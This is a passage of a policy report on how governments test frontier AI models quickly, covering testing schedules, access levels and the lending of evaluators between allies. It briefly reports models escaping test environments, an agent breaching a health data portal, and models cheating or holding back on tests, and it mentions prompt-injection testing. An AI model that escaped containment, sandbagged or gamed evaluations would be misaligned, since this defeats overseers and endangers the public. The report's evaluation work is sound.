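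It is also unclear how these agreements fit with the White House's own testing framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials finalised the framework without saying what it measures or when companies would start using it. Reuters reported in October that CAISI has a role in it. A company could therefore have two voluntary arrangements with the same government, and its lawyers might spend the first day of an emergency working out which one applies.

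### Open-weight models

CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement with the developer, and the developer cannot withdraw access partway through. But the public can usually get the model at the same time, so the assessment comes too late to inform a decision about release and can only help people defend themselves.

In April 2026 CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It ran the model on rented cloud servers and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to show that it had set the model up correctly. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the model was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably the better one, because it chose all nine benchmarks before seeing any results and DeepSeek could not have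 trained on two of them.

CAISI combines its results with item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI converts ability to a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's.

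CAISI next tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Overall, it matched an American model from the previous December, but in hacking it matched one from February. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Claude Mythos Preview 57 percent. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it.

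In the fastest of these assessments, CAISI and UK AISI tested only the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. NIST published the assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 built a full attack on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading American models did so on 20.

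The dates below for GLM-5.2 come from NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and those for an earlier Moonshot model come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

| Model | Released | Testing finished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | By day 24 | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not given | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Day 22 | Day 31 |
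| Kimi K3, hacking only | 16 July 2026 | By day 7 | Day 7 |

Nobody treated these models as an emergency, so the times reflect CAISI's routine speed rather than its fastest. Assessing Kimi K3 took at most a third as long as assessing GLM-5.2, probably because two institutes shared the work and asked a narrower question. CAISI published both July assessments even though the administration had reportedly stopped it from publishing in June, so the halt cannot have been complete.

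Evaluators who tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released presumably had to use Moonshot's own service, where the developer could record their questions. A government would not want to run its secret tests that way.

### What each level of access can show

Closed models have safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers and other filters, which can be switched off. They are also trained to refuse certain requests. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models, it tested the closed models with the filters off but the trained refusals still in place. The closed models' scores could therefore understate what they can do.

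| Access | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Public version | What can an ordinary user get from the model today? |
| Outer filters off | How capable is it in fields that the filters block? |
| Trained refusals removed too | What is its full ability? |
| Complete internal reasoning | Did it cheat, hold back, or suspect a test? |
| Permission to train it further | Could a determined user bring out more? |
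| Weights | Does it have hidden behaviour, and how does it do on secret tests run on government computers? |
| Training records, and staff who can explain them | Had it already seen the tests, and how did a behaviour arise? |

The third level matters most in the first week, and the fourth makes the third's results much easier to trust. With an open-weight model, evaluators start with every level except the last, though they have to remove the refusals themselves. Access agreements should name the level, because "access to the model" could otherwise mean a login that anybody can buy.

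### What must be ready before the first day

Evaluators would need all of the following at the start:

- accounts with each developer and cloud provider, with usage limits high enough for hundreds of simultaneous runs
- isolated computers that a model cannot use to reach the internet
- complete logs, and somebody assigned to watch them while the tests run
- software for running tests, already installed and approved
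- tests in each dangerous field, with the scores of older models
- operators who have run those tests recently

The isolation and logs protect outsiders, as UK AISI's accident in July showed. Khanna's letter cites reports that Kimi K3 got out of another organisation's test environment in August and reached the open internet.

UK AISI's Inspect is the obvious choice of software, because it is free for anyone to use and both governments already use it. An Inspect test consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure by which the model attempts them, and a scorer. The model is set separately, so an evaluator can run an old test on a new model by changing little more than the model's name. Inspect also includes a ready-made agent that lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools, such as a command line, until it gives an answer or runs out of budget. CAISI used this agent on both DeepSeek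 V4 and GLM-5.2. It also adapted ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, to run in Inspect. Someone who learned Inspect in London could probably be useful at CAISI within a day.

Evaluators can use the same software and still get different results. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics tests when CAISI did not use a particular instruction from Z.ai on how to format the answer. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on a well-known programming test, likely because of differences in instructions, agent software and budgets. Teams need to record their settings, because a newcomer who doesn't know which ones were used for earlier models could mistake a change of settings for a capability jump, or miss a real one.

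### When people are the limit and when computing is

A schedule with invented numbers shows which of these preparations would save the most time. Suppose the evaluators have 200 tasks and want five attempts at each, because a model can succeed by luck or fail by accident. At three hours a run, those 1,000 runs take 3,000 hours in total, or two and a half days if 50 run at once.

People then have to read some of the records. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it found a solution by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. If they read one run in five, at 45 minutes each, the reading would take 150 hours, or three days for five people working ten hours a day. They can start as soon as the first runs finish, so the assessment takes a little longer than the slower of the two jobs, running the tests or reading the records.

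| Runs at once | Readers | Computing | Reading | What limits the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 days | 3 days | Computing |
| 50 | 5 | 2.5 days | 3 days | People, narrowly |
| 250 | 5 | 0.5 days | 3 days | People |
| 250 | 20 | 0.5 days | 0.75 days | People, narrowly |
| 10 | 20 | 12.5 days | 0.75 days | Computing |

Five readers can keep up with about 42 simultaneous runs. With fewer runs than that, adding readers hardly helps. In the last row, the government has called in 15 reservists but gets its answer no sooner, because the developer has capped the connection at ten runs at a time. Lifting that cap would save more than a week, and it might take one telephone call if an agreement is already in place.

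Each attempt at a hacking test on a simulated network can take many hours. If an attempt takes 30 hours, extra computing power will not produce its result in 20. If nobody notices a wrong setting until the end, repeating the attempt takes another 30 hours. The team should first do a short trial of every test, then start the longest ones before the others.

### Why existing tests may fail when they are most needed

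A test measures ability well only near its own level of difficulty, and a capability jump takes a model beyond that level. For example, METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present 228 tasks, only 5 of which are that long. If a model solved all five, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be as low as about 55 percent, and evaluators could not tell whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200.

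CAISI's formula shows the same problem. An example has three models, each 400 points more capable than the one before, and two tests of 100 tasks. The previous best model solves half the tasks on the hard test and 99 percent on the easy one.

| Model | Expected score, hard test | Expected score, easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Old best | 50 | 99 |
| 400 points better | 91 | 99.9 |
| 800 points better | 99 | 99.99 |

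The hard test separates all three models. On the easy test, both newer models would usually get everything right, even though one has ten times the other's odds of success on any given task. Some of CAISI's tests are already this easy for current models. On each of its three mathematics tests, all five models in the GLM-5.2 report scored 95 percent or more. ExploitBench still left room for higher scores in July, when the best score was 57 percent.

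IFP assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so CAISI could later move the engineers who built them to other work. This looks wrong for hacking tests, given how quickly UK AISI's simulated networks became inadequate for testing Mythos Preview. The $24.6 million a year that IFP budgets for developing evaluations and standards is probably a permanent cost.

Hard tests also take a long time to make. To know that a task takes a person 40 hours, somebody has to spend 40 hours on it. If three experts each tried 20 such tasks, the work would take 2,400 hours, or 60 working weeks for one person, before any model was tested. Governments should therefore keep some tests that no current model can pass, even though nearly all the scores will be zero in an ordinary month. Tests with no maximum score would also help. For instance, a team could count how many unknown flaws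 a model finds in a large body of software in a day, since no model is likely to find them all.

### AI agents as test writers and operators

AI agents could relieve both shortages, and CAISI already uses them for some of this work. One of its private tests measures whether an attacker can take over a model by hiding instructions in emails or documents the model reads. An automated system searches for attacks suited to each model, which people would do slowly. In other tests, AI models grade the answers. During an emergency, agents could also convert existing tests to run in Inspect, or write new versions of old tasks so that a model cannot have memorised the solutions.

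Using AI agents to write or run tests is safest where a computer can check the results. On ExploitBench, software confirms how far each attack got, so it matters little whether a person or an agent wrote the task. Results in biology are harder to check. CAISI's test of biological safeguards measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. An agent could run that test overnight, but a biologist would still have to judge whether any of the answers were dangerous.

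Agents can sort records quickly but may miss the ones that matter. Suppose a model cheated in 20 of the 1,000 runs, and an agent catches 90 percent of the cheating but also flags 5 percent of the honest runs. It flags 67 runs, which five people can read in a day, and misses two in which the model cheated. If the evaluators then read 50 of the unflagged runs, they have about a one in ten chance of finding either of those two. A better check would be to add a dozen records of known cheating and count how many the agent catches.

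The bigger problem is that after a sudden jump, older agents may be unable to invent tasks hard enough for the new model or detect a subtle trick in its work. The new model might manage both, but it would be evaluating itself, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Hugging Face investigation. Using agents from a different developer reduces the risk, though all models learn from much of the same text and may miss the same problems. The agents can prepare and sort, but a person should check every finding that would lead to a restriction, along with many of the reported failures.

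### The proposal for a larger CAISI

Most of these preparations need money before anything has gone wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo based on figures from mid-2025, proposes an enlarged center, CAISI+, that would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

The money would pay for 80 to 150 technical staff, new test platforms, an emergency response branch and a highly secure computing facility. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per person, the technical staff would cost $28 million to $52.5 million a year, or roughly a third to two fifths of the running costs.

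The secure facility would hold closed models' weights and run tests that use very sensitive material, such as nuclear weapons design. It would have no connection to outside networks and would have to withstand the most capable foreign intelligence services. It need not be big. The memo cites an estimate that such work needs only 128 to 512 advanced processors, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its 2024 models. Assuming each processor costs about $40,000 installed, 512 would cost roughly $20 million, so most of the set-up money would presumably go on the building and its security. The memo also says that no existing data centre is secure enough and that reaching the necessary standard would take new research, so the facility's cost and opening date are both uncertain.

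IFP's larger plan, at $84 million a year, falls within the same range. It sets aside much less for computing, about $5.7 million a year by its formula, and does not include a secure facility. IFP's approach seems sufficient for a first assessment, because a developer can run the model on its own machines while officials direct the tests. A secure facility becomes important when a government wants to examine the weights for hidden behaviour, or cannot trust the developer to run the right model.

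The memo's cheaper recommendations would help more in the first week. One would make CAISI's director, by law, the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, with the power to call emergency meetings of senior officials. In June 2026, that might have allowed the Treasury Secretary to hear CAISI's view before the order against Anthropic went out. Two others are planned for the first six months. The first would set rules for emergency access to models, building on the voluntary agreements, and the second would allow interim use of the Energy Department's classified computers.

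The full plan would take more than 18 months. Its author wanted it finished by early 2027 and warned that work had to begin immediately, but CAISI's allocation is still $10 million, and even the lower running cost is nearly seven times that. With a smaller increase, CAISI could reasonably put off the facility and spend first on building hard tests and keeping a few people practised in running them. A developer under pressure might lend computing power within a day, but the tests would have to exist already.

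## Lending evaluators between allied governments

A government without hard tests of its own could borrow an ally's, along with the people who know how to run them. Several governments have agreed to look into this, but none seems to have lent another a team of AI evaluators in an emergency. The closest working examples are arrangements for responding to nuclear accidents and cyberattacks.

### The American and British institutes

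On 1 April 2024 the United States and Britain signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluation, test at least one publicly accessible model together, and "explore personnel exchanges". They would share information only as national laws and their contracts allowed, so a developer's confidentiality terms could still prevent one institute from sharing its findings with the other. The US Department of Commerce hoped the exchanges would create a "collective pool of expertise". Neither government seems to have published how many staff, if any, have moved between the institutes.

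In late 2024, the institutes published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A wider technology deal between the two governments in September 2025 again mentioned exchanging staff, but Washington suspended work on it three months later. In July 2026, Transformer wrote that the institutes "technically" had a memorandum. That month they assessed Kimi K3 together within a week of its release, so practical cooperation had survived, at least on a Chinese model.

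British access to American models was less certain. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

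Cairncross, the national cyber director, was also closely involved with CAISI, the British institute's American partner. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the Commerce Secretary had invited him and another White House official to co-manage CAISI in about April. The link between the two institutes evidently did not prevent the block.

Britain regained access in October after its AI minister, Narayan, lobbied for it, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

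### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

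The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean evaluators ran the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three public tests of mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge. The network reports that the teams met weekly, used two software platforms, and recorded settings such as how random the model's answers were. Small differences in method still affected the results, even though the questions were simple and the teams had about two months.

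The second exercise, in early 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States among the participants. The third exercise, published that July, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

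*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains why it can be hard to reproduce a result across countries. Evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but to measure a model's full ability they should not insist on identical prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Two competent teams could therefore get different scores from the same model, and would have to compare their records to find out why.

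The guide does not cover safeguard testing, expert assessment or the interpretation of results, and it mostly leaves agent testing to other guides. A rapid assessment would probably need all four. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They have no published duty to help one another in an emergency, and there seems to be no register of evaluators they could send.

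### Two working systems of mutual aid

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards, runs such a register, called the Response and Assistance Network. Governments use it to list the help they could offer after a nuclear or radiological emergency, such as decontamination advice, radiation dose assessment, or laboratory analysis of soil and food. The number of participating countries grew from 30 in 2016 to 43 by March 2024, according to Gulf Today (2024).

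When an affected state asks the IAEA for help, the agency's emergency centre gives initial advice and may send a fact-finding mission, which recommends whether teams registered by other countries should follow (IAEA, *International assistance*). A registered country can still refuse, and the United Arab Emirates, for instance, will send help only after its own approval process. Harvey, writing for the IAEA, reports that the agency practises the procedure every year and that 39 states took part over three days in March 2019.

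The EU Cybersecurity Reserve uses private security firms instead. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it with €36 million from an agreement with the European Commission (*ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025). At an assumed €1,500 a day, that would buy 24,000 days of work. The governing regulation (available on EUR-Lex) requires a country to take its own measures before it asks for help, and gives ENISA 48 hours to answer a member state. That deadline does not cover the experts' arrival.

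| | Nuclear network | EU Cybersecurity Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Who helps | Teams and laboratories that governments have registered | Private firms under contract |
| Who receives the request | The IAEA | ENISA, for member states |
| Capacity | 43 countries in March 2024 | €36 million |
| Payment | The lender may offer help free, otherwise the state that asked reimburses it | The EU |
| Claims for damage | The state that asked normally handles them | Contracts set the terms, and the Commission, ENISA and users have no contractual liability to third parties |
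| Known uses | A Mexican team in Honduras in 2010, equipment for Ukraine | Moldova, with other users undisclosed |

The nuclear network's rules on payment and damage come from a 1986 convention on assistance, although states can opt out of some of them. The network has also handled quite small jobs. In Honduras, for example, a member of the Mexican team inspected a recovered radioactive source made for cancer treatment, according to IAEA (2016).

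The Reserve's record is harder to judge. Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* reported in 2026 that Moldova was the only non-EU country to have benefited from it, and that ENISA would not give details of services or users. The Commission has until 5 February 2027 to evaluate the Reserve, including its average response time.

Three rules in the regulation behind the Reserve would suit AI evaluators. If several countries ask for help at once, officials rank the requests by each incident's severity, likely impact and risk of spreading across borders, and by what each country has already done for itself. Working days not needed for emergencies can go to training and exercises. Under a separate part of the regulation, the EU can pay when one member state sends its own specialists to another. In justified cases it can cover costs from before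 the application, so a government can send people before it applies.

But the Reserve can buy help from a large industry of firms that clean up after cyberattacks. No comparable industry exists for eliciting dangerous abilities from new models, so an AI version would have to depend largely on governments' own staff, as the nuclear network does.

### Six British evaluators for Canada

Suppose Canadian officials learn on a Monday that a new American model has broken into a copy of a bank's network during a test in Toronto. Canada has an AI Safety Institute but wants more people who have tested models this capable. It asks Britain for six: one to lead elicitation, three to run tests, and two experienced hackers to judge the results.

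The UK and Canada have no agreement that covers lending each other evaluators. In 2024 they promised measures to "facilitate professional exchanges and secondments", according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. When they renewed the partnership in October 2026, they were still only "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities", according to the text printed in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

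The developer has to give permission first. Britain's voluntary access agreement lets the institute test models for the British government, and its staff probably cannot use the same accounts on Canada's behalf without asking. If Canada has only the version sold to customers, the six would have less access in Ottawa than they had in London.

The US government may also object. Most technology can go from the United States to Canada without an export licence, but an order like the one against Anthropic in June would stop both the Canadians and the British. A request like September's could make both wait until American officials had finished their own tests. Canada should therefore call Washington first, because American officials could either let the work go ahead or tell Canada that CAISI already has the answer.

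Clearances should cause less trouble. Britain and Canada belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and their renewed partnership uses the alliance's channels for sensitive reports. The British government could probably confirm a British visitor's clearance within a few days.

The governments could divide command as the nuclear convention does, with the receiving state directing the overall work on its territory and the lender's team leader supervising the team. Canada would decide what it needed to know, and the British leader would choose the techniques and could stop a dangerous run. If a test still damaged someone's computers, Canada would handle the claims, as the receiving state does under the convention.

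The worst argument could be over who owns the findings, because a weakness the team discovers in Ottawa might also threaten hospitals in Manchester. A short agreement could give Canada the report, let Britain use the results immediately for its own defence, and require someone to tell the developer about weaknesses it can repair. Britain would still own the test questions. The developer would have to accept these terms too, or its confidentiality agreement might stop Canada from warning Canadian banks.

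Britain could instead run the tests in London and send Canada the results. The times below are estimates that assume Washington does not object.

| | Six people go to Ottawa | Britain tests in London |
|---|---|---|
| Start of testing | Thursday or Friday | Tuesday |
| First usable result | The following Monday or Tuesday | Thursday or Friday |
| Developer's consent | For visitors to test on Canada's behalf | To share the results |
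| What Canada can check | Every record | Whatever Britain sends |
| Cost to Britain | Six people gone for two weeks or more | Several days' work by people it can reassign |

London seems the better place to assess the model itself. Britain's evaluators would already have their software, isolated computers and scores from older models there, and they may have tested the model before its release. Canada could send two of its own people to watch, and Britain could lend one evaluator to explain the results to ministers in Ottawa.

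Sending people makes more sense when the evidence cannot leave Canada. If the model had broken into the real bank, investigators would need the bank's logs and staff, and perhaps access to government networks. A longer posting between emergencies would also let Canadian evaluators learn the British tests and run them at home next time.

### When every ally has the same emergency

Lending works well when emergencies are local. A radioactive source lost in Honduras did not endanger Mexico, so Mexico could spare a team. But a company can release an AI model in dozens of countries on the same day, and each government will want its own evaluators at home.

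Suppose each of five allies has an emergency in one week out of ten. If these emergencies are unrelated, a country in trouble will almost always find at least one of the other four free, since the chance that all four are busy is 1 in 10,000. But if every emergency comes from a model available in all five countries, they will all have their emergencies at the same time, and none will be free to help the others.

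Britain would be stretched most if several allies asked for evaluators at once. It has signed a memorandum with Australia that will "open the door to staff exchanges", according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, and an agreement with Germany on research and testing. After the Mythos evaluation in April, its technology secretary said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). If Britain has about 14 hacking specialists and sends six to Canada, the remaining eight would be too few to send six each to Australia and Germany.

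Allied governments don't each need a full team, because they are all asking about the same model. Suppose five governments want tests in four fields, and each field takes six people. Working separately, they would need 120 people. One shared assessment would need 24, or 48 if a second team repeated everything. The argument for sharing is strong, especially since most of the five could not find 24 suitable people on their own.

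Shared testing makes mistakes more dangerous. If each team had an independent 30 percent chance of missing an ability, two teams would both miss it 9 percent of the time, and five teams would all miss it only 0.2 percent of the time. In practice, the gain from five would be smaller because teams that use the same software and public tests tend to miss the same things. Two teams that choose their own elicitation techniques are probably a reasonable compromise.

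The allies would also have to trust results they could not fully inspect. Canada's AI Safety Institute has argued for being open about methods but withholding sensitive test questions and ways to bypass safeguards. That is sensible, but a partner may then receive a score without seeing the test that produced it. Governments could build this trust through routine joint tests, in which each sees how the other's past results held up.

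Shared testing also can't cover questions specific to one country, such as whether a model could attack the software that runs Canadian power stations. Each country needs some evaluators of its own for these questions, though far fewer than for a full assessment.

### Divided loyalties

An evaluator lent to an ally still works for her own government. If a British evaluator lent to Canada found a flaw that exposed British hospitals, she would feel obliged to report it home, whatever her agreement said. It is better for the agreement to allow this openly and require her to tell Canada at the same time. Britain may also want to keep a useful hacking technique secret for its intelligence agencies, while Canada wants to repair the flaw it exploits.

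Commercial and diplomatic interests are harder to deal with. According to NIST, CAISI's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If an American evaluator on loan to Canada found an American model safe enough to stay on sale, Canadians could reasonably wonder whether that task had influenced her, even if she was right. British evaluators depend on American companies for access and might hesitate to embarrass one on another country's behalf. Canada could reduce the problem by asking for the records behind any reassuring finding and having its own staff repeat a few of the tests.

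### States without their own evaluators

Some countries could not repeat any tests. Australia was still setting up its institute in May 2026. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June, and that officials disclosed the breach in September. Countries with fewer specialists than Australia would be more exposed.

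The most useful thing an ally could send is probably a short warning that tells hospitals, banks and power companies what to repair first. An ally can send it to 50 countries as easily as to one, and the recipients need ordinary security staff to act on it, not AI evaluators. For a government that has to decide whether to restrict a model, an ally could add a summary of the results and one adviser for a week, much as the IAEA gives advice or sends a small fact-finding mission before any larger team. The adviser could start by establishing which decision the work will inform and what results would change it, as France's evaluation institute recommends for evaluators with few resources.

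Even this modest help takes preparation. A non-EU country can use the Cybersecurity Reserve only if it has an association agreement, has described its cyber defences, and has the approval of the EU's member governments. Each approval lasts at most a year. Ukraine obtained that approval in June 2026, more than four years after Russia's full-scale invasion. An AI warning system could require much less, perhaps only a named official who answers the phone at night, can receive confidential material, and knows which companies run the country's essential computers.
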